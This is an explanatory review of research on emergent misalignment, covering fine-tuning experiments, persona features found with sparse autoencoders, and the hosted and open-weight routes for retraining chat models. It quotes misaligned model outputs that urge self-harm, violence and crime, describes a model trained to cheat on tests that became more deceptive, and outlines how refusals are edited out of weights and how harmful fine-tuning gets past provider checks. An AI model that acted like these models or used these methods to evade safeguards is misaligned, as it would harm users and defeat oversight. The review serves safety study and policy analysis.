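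Comparisons between datasets also need to control for how much each model has learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually grew as training loss fell, for example in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. If researchers compare two datasets after the same number of training steps, one model may therefore have learned more than the other.

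Fine-tuning on harmless text that is neither offensive nor odd might also cause harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then testing them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Forum text could have a similar effect. For example, a model might learn flippancy from replies to a question about pavements, where it is appropriate, and then be flippant with a user who has had enough of their husband and asks what to do.

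If the model is carrying a habit from one setting into another, the test questions most like the training data should bring out the worst answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with narrowly harmful training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be more evil when the test question was closer to the training data, as measured inside the original model (the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). Nobody in the forum discussions tried this measurement on gross or profane data.

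To separate offensiveness from oddness, researchers could vary them independently. The examples here are invented.

| | Expected answer | Unexpected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What might I see in a forest? "Oak trees." | What might I see in a forest? "A piano tuner." |
| Gross | What does a farmer shovel out of a cowshed? "Manure." | What might I see in a library? "Manure." |

If the offensive subject causes the damage, training on the cowshed answers should do some damage even though the model would have predicted them. If oddness causes it, training on the piano tuner answers should do as much damage as training on the answers about manure in the library. Researchers would again need matched starting losses and several runs on each set. As another commenter on Bostock's post suggested, they could also check whether each kind of training moves the model's activations in the harmfulness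 direction that Zhao and colleagues identified.

Forum posts are usually both offensive and odd by a chat model's standards, so anyone who wants to train on them would benefit from knowing which property causes the damage. Removing slurs and filth from the data should help if the offensive content is the cause, but if the oddness is, a cleaned-up version of the same posts could be nearly as harmful.

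## Broad misalignment and the persona explanation

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. For example, a chat model fine-tuned on reckless advice about cars may give dangerous answers about medicine, or tell a bored user to commit a crime. The best-known explanation is that such training strengthens a persona, a consistent character that the model's answers seem to come from. Nearly all the evidence for this explanation comes from training on answers that language models wrote, so it is hard to apply to fringe and offensive text from the internet.

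### What counts as emergent misalignment

Domingues and colleagues count harmful behaviour as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning increased it, the question and the harmful content both lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change is not simply a loss of ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice. The model will plausibly answer "How do I make a quick buck?" badly, but researchers have to discard that answer because the model was trained to give that kind of advice.

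Emergent misalignment is distinct from toxicity and from the loss of refusals. Suppose a model is trained on reckless car advice, and a user then tells it they are bored. If the model suggests loosening the neighbour's garden steps, that is emergent misalignment. The user asked for nothing harmful, and the answer contains no insult. If the model calls the user a bore and recommends a walk, it is only being toxic. If the user asks how to loosen the steps and the model explains, it no longer refuses a harmful request.

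A judge model may mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to have the judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves,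 recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity.

In a control run, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. That model did not become misaligned, so insecure code alone cannot be the cause. The assistant's implied character seems to matter more, since it is malicious to slip a flaw into the work of someone who trusts you, but not to provide an example they requested. If the same holds for dark text, a model would learn less about how to behave from an insult that a user asked for than from an insult in reply to a polite question.

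Fine-tuning on insecure code has triggered broad misalignment only weakly in other models. Among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports the effect only in those specialised for programming. Gupta and colleagues cite a later replication with a rate of 4.0%, slightly below the 4.5% they measured after training on harmless answers about excrement.

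### Bad advice in other subjects

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* showed that the effect does not depend on code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

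They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 questions. Their fairly strict definition of misalignment covered malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

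Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on the obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the judge classed as incoherent.

The researchers also trained a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This is a problem for the rival account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which holds that narrow training erodes a model's earlier alignment. The helpful-only model had no safety training to erode, so that kind of erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning could still have eroded the effects of its other post-training.

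Another experiment used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded wrong answers, so the model learned from a score and had no bad text to copy. It still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or an "edgy persona".

### Finding the persona inside the model

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

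h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each a is how strongly that direction is present. Nearly all the a values are zero. OpenAI's dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called features, and only 64 could be active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. OpenAI trained the autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model, so its features represent concepts the model learned in pretraining.

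The search for features that control misalignment had four steps.

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test questions, and calculate how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations while it writes, which changes h to h + αd, where α sets the strength. Keep α low enough that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
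4. Keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment, and check that subtracting them makes the fine-tuned models behave better.

The researchers called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and in chats it responded to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activation had risen more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

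Many of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Training on obviously wrong answers raised a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong answers raised one for understatement, so the fine-tuned models had not all moved towards the same character. The sarcasm features are particularly relevant to forum text, which contains plenty of mockery, but no model in this study was trained on forum text.

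Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, strengthening the most effective feature made only 16% of answers misaligned. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had risen most caused almost no misalignment, so the effect did not come from strengthening features in general.

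### Small amounts of bad data

The OpenAI team also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice was enough to produce misalignment when it made up 25% of the answers, while insecure code had to make up 75%. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the answers were incorrect and the measured misalignment was still zero.

That makes the feature a possible early warning, but the 25% and 75% figures are not safe limits, because the researchers tested only a few mixtures and asked questions unrelated to the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) is about models whose misalignment stays hidden until the prompt triggers it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, describes one such model, trained on both harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It usually behaved normally but became misaligned when the prompt resembled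 the harmful part of its training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model on forum data containing a little reckless advice could miss a similar problem if they test it only with general questions.

### Testing the persona explanation

The explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has three premises.

1. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and keeps features that represent them.
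2. Fine-tuning on narrow bad answers strengthens those features, because a malicious character makes the answers more probable and so lowers the training loss.
3. The strengthened features affect answers on other subjects too, because the character behaves badly in general.

There is good evidence that the features exist before fine-tuning. Steering produces misalignment in models never trained on bad answers, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that stronger steering produces more of it while the answers stay fluent.

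It is less certain which pretraining text the features come from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the features, and found fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political blogs. This shows what the features respond to, but the models may never have been trained on those pages. *Alignment Pretraining* changed the pretraining text itself, including by filtering it or adding more examples of well-behaved AI. All four of its models still became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If the bad characters come from pretraining, they probably do not come only from writing about AI. Ordinary fiction, which has many villains, could be another source.

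The claim that bad answers strengthen these features fits the comparison between wrong and correct advice. It also fits the control in which users asked for insecure code, since an honest teacher would write such code too. But the proposed reason, that a malicious character lowers the loss, is an inference, and some data fits it poorly. Gupta and colleagues found misaligned answers after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and there is no obvious reason why a malicious character would have those tastes. A contrarian character might, so the explanation may need to include characters that aren't malicious.

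Steering in both directions is strong evidence that the features can control behaviour on unrelated subjects. In Vetter and colleagues' misaligned Llama model, strengthening a feature for the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But steering the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reverse it, so different training sets may cause misalignment through different features. The toxic persona feature can also become more active without broad misalignment, as it did in a GPT-4o model that the OpenAI team trained to cheat on programming tests. That model's misalignment score on the 44 questions was zero, although it became more deceptive in other tests.

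Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They first looked for a shared direction of misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction for a model trained on bad medical advice was nearly unrelated to the one for a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered it to 1.3%. This is good evidence against a single misaligned persona shared by all such models.

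They also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, evil answers became less common as questions moved away from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the instructed models, the average was −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. However, the instructed models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma 3. Models instructed to be evil therefore do not seem to share a single pattern that fine-tuned models could differ from.

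The persona explanation remains viable in a weaker form, in which training strengthens several bad characters and ties them more closely to some contexts than to others. Qureshi reports that Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, still guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in models works through personas, though reward-seeking may be an exception.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

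Training answers don't have to be harmful to cause broad misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. Misaligned answers made up 4% of the model's responses to unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The model's general ability hardly changed.

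After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The researchers suggest that this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested the idea by training the model on two sets of texts about false versions of 12 recent news events. The first set was written under instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The second described a world in which the outcome was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. In general, the more strongly a model still represented the true outcome after training, the more misaligned it was.

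Persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as dishonesty, could not predict this difference. The two kinds of text scored about the same on all eight vectors, and content filters flagged almost none of either. But the models trained on wrong answers in the first experiment moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming. One way to reconcile these results is that a model trained to say what it represents as false learns the character of a liar. If so, scanning a text alone would not show whether it teaches lying, because that depends on what the model already believes.

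### How broad the effect is

Some researchers think "broad" is the wrong word. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, one commenter argued that the misalignment mostly crosses topics within a fairly narrow domain, requests for open-ended advice. If so, the experiments show how poorly misalignment spreads. Someone replied that the dispute depended on how "broad" is defined.

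Li and colleagues' work supports the commenter. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average when the training data was written as code instead of advice. The standard questions are conversational, so a model trained on conversational advice doesn't have to generalize as far.

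Domingues and colleagues ran a wider test, using a benchmark of 3,202 items across eight behaviours. For each model, they removed the items that matched its training subject. The table gives the average shift over the 13 training sets, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
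| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Broad" seems fair for Ministral, which got much worse on nearly every measure, though it lost 6.7 points of general ability, which may explain part of the change. The word fits Gemma 4 less well, because about 70% of its total shift was in deception. The two newest models changed least overall, but that may not mean newer models are safer. The researchers suspect the fine-tuning method reached fewer of the relevant parts of Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design.

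Models trained on correct answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the wrong answers caused most of the shifts. Some of the shifts might come from models refusing less often, since the tests for dangerous content include direct requests for harmful help. But average refusal rates fell by at most 6.3 percentage points, and they rose for all three Gemma models.

Results on the benchmark also conflict. On the original eight questions, the eight models trained on one set of wrong mathematics averaged 0% misaligned answers, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got over 60% from theirs. The two groups used different models, wrong answers and training procedures, so each result could be right for its own conditions, but the rate from one experiment is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

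### Whether real dark text has this effect

People wrote very little of the training data in these experiments. A language model wrote the profane answers in the informal experiment on swearing. The OpenAI team did test some human-written data, including 6,000 pieces of vulnerable code, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics problems, and 1,876 defective questions and answers on general topics. The defects in the last set included missing context and violations of OpenAI's content policy.

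Some of the resulting models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but they were also incoherent. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Models trained on flawed data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. One model trained on ordinary Python functions advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning. The researchers thought that training on unfamiliar human text had made the models' output "garbled and spicy", and that some of it happened to look malicious.

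The helpful-only GPT-4o reacted differently. It scored 7% for misalignment before any further training, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked about an ordinary problem. Training on harmless human text as much as tripled that score, while its answers stayed coherent. The misaligned answers were still mostly of the same few types, so the training amplified an existing fault without spreading it to new subjects. Someone who adds forum text to a model whose refusals are already gone should probably worry more about amplifying existing faults than about creating a new persona.

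None of those datasets consisted of hateful forum talk. Vetter and colleagues came closer by choosing web pages that strongly activated misalignment features, including stories of villains and domination. A language model wrote a suitable question for each page, and another cleaned up the page while keeping its content and tone. For comparison, a model also wrote new questions and answers on the same themes. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, trained on 1,000 examples of each kind at two strengths.

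| Training text | Strength | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pages, cleaned up | Weak | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Human pages, cleaned up | Strong | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New model-written answers | Weak | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| New model-written answers | Strong | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written pages do not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while model-written answers on the same themes do. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast is smaller than it looks. If the reported percentages are shares of the 240 answers collected from each model, the misalignment rates among coherent answers after strong training were about 7% for the human pages and 12% for the model-written answers. Chance could explain that gap. The difference in coherence is much clearer. The themes also mattered, because model-written answers based on random web pages produced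 a misalignment rate of only 4.0%.

Raw pages worked even less well, and the models often replied with text resembling a web page. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern without training, by placing harmful answers in a model's prompt. When the prompt presented bad financial advice as examples of an assistant's replies, the judge model rated 27.5% of the later answers as broadly misaligned. The rate was far lower when the same advice appeared as a document to continue. Both results suggest raw forum posts are less likely to cause emergent misalignment than the same posts arranged as an assistant's replies.

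Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training on hateful forum posts causes broad misalignment. The 49 training sets that Domingues and colleagues gathered from the literature include wrong advice, political opinions and flattery, but none has a label that suggests such posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) did use text from /pol/, but had a language model remove the toxicity first. The fine-tuned model then answered 92% of questions about facts from the posts correctly, and another model mistook its replies for human writing 31% of the time, up from 4% before training. Those results measure knowledge and style, and the toxicity that was removed is probably what would matter most for misalignment.

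The posts could also do harm through their falsehoods. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, training a chat model to give a conspiracy theory it firmly disbelieves as its own answer might misalign it. Training it on a long thread that builds a consistent story around the same theory might do less damage. To check, researchers could train copies of one chat model on the same hateful posts as raw text, as an assistant's replies, and as replies reworded by a language model, with matching inoffensive posts for each version. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written wording made the difference, and this comparison would separate the two.

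## Access through a company's interface and access through the weights

A chat model can be retrained on forum posts through hosted fine-tuning or, if its weights are open, by downloading it. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends the text to a company, which trains the model on its own servers and lets the customer use the result through its interface. The company can reject the text, test the trained model and close the customer's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control over people who download them, and they can train the model anywhere.

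### How the two routes differ

Some companies also train open models for their customers, which combines the two kinds of access. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service that turns open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own". The customer writes the training procedure and Together runs the computers. Thinking Machines sells a similar service called Tinker.

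| | Closed model on a company's servers | Open model on a company's servers | Open model on the modifier's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the trained weights | The company | The company, and the customer if downloads are allowed | The modifier |
| Who can see the training text | The company and the customer | The company and the customer | The modifier |
| Checks before training | The company can reject the text | The company can reject the text | None |
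| Checks after training | The company can block the model | The company can block it on its own servers | Only the modifier's own |
| Monitoring of use | The company can monitor all use | Only on the company's servers | None |
| Withdrawing access | The company can shut the model down | Only for copies on the company's servers | Impossible |

Hosted services also limit how a customer can train. According to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's service requires training text in the form of conversations, in files smaller than 512 MB, and uses LoRA instead of full training. Kilcher could not have made GPT-4chan on such a service, because he trained it on raw threads, and a 512 MB file would leave less than four bytes for each of the 134.5 million posts. A customer would have to rearrange forum posts as an assistant's replies, which are probably more likely than raw threads to cause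 broad misalignment. Someone with the weights can train on raw text or conversations, and can also choose full training, which weakened refusals more than LoRA did in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers more freedom than most hosted services. According to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova Forge, Nova 2 Omni*, customers can start from versions of Amazon's Nova models saved during training and mix their own data with Amazon's. Nova Forge is the hosted service that comes closest to Li and colleagues' experiment, which mixed 4chan posts into pretraining data. VentureBeat reports that Reddit has used Nova Forge to build a moderation tool. The customer's model runs on Amazon's servers, and Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, notes that Amazon's documentation describes no way to export the weights.

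### A provider's checks

Microsoft first scans the training text for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. If the scan finds anything above severity thresholds that customers cannot change, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. The scan is automatic, and Microsoft says it keeps no training data from these evaluations, only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the finished model.

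This kind of scan checks the content of the text, regardless of how the customer plans to use it. De Kock and colleagues used millions of extremist posts to improve a detector of radical content, and a scan for hate could reject those posts just as it would reject the data of someone building a hateful chatbot. Moderation researchers may therefore need open weights.

After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks it if too many of its answers are harmful. If a customer pauses a fine-tuning job on an OpenAI model, the partly trained version has to go through safety evaluation before anyone can use it.

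OpenAI's tests are broader. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, threats, propaganda, instructions for illicit acts, and advice that violates the company's policies. OpenAI blocks a model if its pass rate in any category falls below that category's threshold.

A pass threshold limits how often a fine-tuned model may give harmful answers, whereas the research compares the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a provider allows harmful answers to 5% of the test requests in a category. A model that goes from 0.5% to 4% passes, although it has become eight times as likely to give a harmful answer. That may be a sensible rule for a company deciding what to host, but a pass does not show that fine-tuning left the model's safety behaviour intact. OpenAI does not give its thresholds in its guide, and it advises customers to run their own evaluations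 as well.

The tests also do little to screen out rudeness. OpenAI's harassment category covers only harassment that includes violence or serious harm, and no other category covers ordinary insults, so a model that insulted its users could presumably pass. Hosting companies do not necessarily object to mild rudeness. The sample training data in Microsoft's fine-tuning guide comes from a sarcastic chatbot, which gives the capital of France as "Paris, as if everyone doesn't know that already."

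Microsoft's guide is less reliable on the number of examples needed. It sets a minimum of ten and says that so few will not noticeably influence a model's responses. Henderson and colleagues point out in their 2024 policy brief that so few examples did noticeably affect refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The guide's claim may still be true when a company is teaching a model its house style.

Once a model is in use, the provider can monitor it. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful output from Gemini models but do not directly influence the model's behaviour, so in principle they can still work on a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. If Google's classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts for up to 30 days to investigate, although customers can ask to opt out.

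Amazon adjusts its monitoring to the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, and it exempts the open gpt-oss models from this rule. The exemption makes some sense, because a customer Amazon cut off could run the same model elsewhere.

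The company that monitors a model is often not the one that made it. When Microsoft hosts another developer's model in its serverless service, it does not share customers' prompts or the model's outputs with that developer. This protects customers' privacy, but the developer has to rely on Microsoft to look for misuse.

Researchers have got harmful training past checks of this kind in published tests, and Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no available safeguard was guaranteed to prevent it.

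### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (April 2024) reported that thousands of organizations had used the company's fine-tuning service to train hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding the service down.

OpenAI set three cut-off dates for fine-tuning. From 7 May, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

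Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they were made from. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can expect to use it for about eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

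OpenAI gave practical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. A customer who posted part of the email on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, speculated that the company might want to save money. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in either the quoted email or the published timetable.

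OpenAI had already stopped adding new models to its fine-tuning service. In April 2026 its public list of models for fine-tuning did not include the GPT-5 family, and its guide to supervised fine-tuning names only three versions of GPT-4.1. By then, outsiders needed a private arrangement to fine-tune a leading OpenAI model.

### What other companies offer

Customers can still fine-tune some closed models elsewhere, including OpenAI's. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) stated that Microsoft would let its existing customers keep training both models after their normal retirement. According to Microsoft's retirement schedule, these customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. For new customers, training was due to end when the original models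 retired in October 2026. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lists GPT-5, which customers can fine-tune by invitation only.

Google has a similar service for its own models, described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. In June 2026, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* reported that Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 models. But in a forum post titled *Allowlist request*, a developer who wanted to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite said that only the 2.5 models appeared as options and asked Google for access.

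All the large cloud companies also let customers fine-tune some open models. Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). In February 2026, AWS announced that customers could train gpt-oss and Qwen models by rewarding good answers (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*). Amazon's separate SageMaker service covers a wider range of models.

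| Company | Closed models for fine-tuning | Open models for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers until 6 January 2027 | None listed |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for existing customers, GPT-5 by invitation | Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, some possibly restricted | Llama 3.1 and others |
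| Amazon | Nova | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss |
| Together AI | None listed | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and others |

Sawers adds that Amazon still offers fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude to businesses, without saying which versions.

Customers have to follow the host's rules as well as pass its checks. Google Cloud has an acceptable use policy and a separate list of prohibited uses for generative AI. It also promises in its privacy guide that customers' fine-tuning data remains theirs and that it will not train its own models on that data without permission. A rule against misuse is harder to enforce if the host has promised not to look at most of what customers do, so enforcement depends heavily on the automatic classifiers.

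### Open weights as the remaining route

Most of the closed models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, but the newest open models are more recent. Two Chinese companies put out models in 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October that, according to researchers, China's use of open weights was closing the gap in AI ability with the United States. Open weights are now the main option for an outsider who has no invitation and wants to retrain a model close to the best available.

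Large models are expensive to train, so many people who fine-tune them will rent computers from a company such as Together. The host could screen the training text or test the finished model, but it has less power than OpenAI has over GPT-4.1, because a customer it refuses can take the same open model to another host or to rented machines that nobody supervises.

A modifier can also train a model in one place and run it in another. Microsoft now lets customers upload open models they have fine-tuned elsewhere and run them through a partner, Fireworks AI. The host can monitor how people use such a model but has had no chance to screen the training text.

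Nobody can withdraw weights once people have copied them. People had already copied GPT-4chan by the time Hugging Face disabled access to it, and the same would be true of GLM-5.3 if Z.ai tried to withdraw it.

### Removing refusals without any training text

The most prominent modified model of 2026 was a version of GLM-5.3 that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, released on 31 August and advertises as AI that "doesn't say no". The company made it without using fringe or offensive text. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company edited the weights directly to remove the mechanism behind the model's refusals. The company says the edit left the model's reasoning and programming ability unchanged.

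An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company markets the new model for offensive cybersecurity work and for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

There is demand for this. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Wright thinks removing the safeguards altogether is a reckless response to excessive refusals, and an investor quoted in the article, Ejaaz Amahadeen, called the release a "nightmare scenario" that would encourage a grey market in similar models. Both sides have a point, since a model that helps a security tester break into a client's network will also help someone break in without permission.

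The release is evidence about loss of refusal and should not count as evidence about fringe or offensive text. An edited model does not necessarily become rude or hateful. Hawkins and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model without refusals and found it hardly more toxic than the original. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Abliteration's model and a model trained on 4chan as two examples of the same thing, even if both are labelled "uncensored".

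### Whether a closed model open to fine-tuning is as risky as an open one

In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues argued that regulators were paying too much attention to the difference between open and closed models. If customers can fine-tune a closed model, they wrote, its risks are "much closer" to those of an open one. The stronger claim that the risks are nearly equal would need four premises.

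1. Companies keep closed models safe mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests.
2. Customers can remove those refusals cheaply by fine-tuning.
3. The companies' checks cannot reliably stop them.
4. A closed model that has stopped refusing is about as dangerous as an open model that has stopped refusing.

The second premise has good support. In the experiments behind the brief, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals even more than it weakened those of Llama 2, an open model.

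The first premise leaves out filters and monitoring, which do not depend on the model refusing requests. A customer who has trained away the refusals still has to send every request through the company's servers.

The third premise is true if "reliably" means every time, but imperfect checks can still be useful. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface, it carried out fewer harmful requests than before. That was only one model, but the contrast with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests that the 2023 figures may overstate how easily a customer could later weaken a model's safety behaviour through the interface.

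The last premise is the weakest because a company can withdraw a closed model. Suppose 100 people want a model that will help them commit fraud. A company's checks stop half of them, and its monitoring cuts off the rest after an average of one month, allowing 50 months of misuse in total. If all 100 instead download an open model and use it for two years, the total is 2,400 months. These invented numbers illustrate how two models that are equally likely to help with a crime can carry very different risks.

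The ability to withdraw access matters less when a single answer can do great harm, because closing an account a month after someone has obtained instructions for a weapon is too late. The stronger version of the argument is more convincing for that kind of harm, provided that the closed model can supply the dangerous information and the filters miss the request. A closed model could even be more dangerous than an open one if it could supply more of this information than any open model.

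OpenAI scheduled every fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026, including any that customers had trained to be harmful. Meta cannot shut down the modified copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

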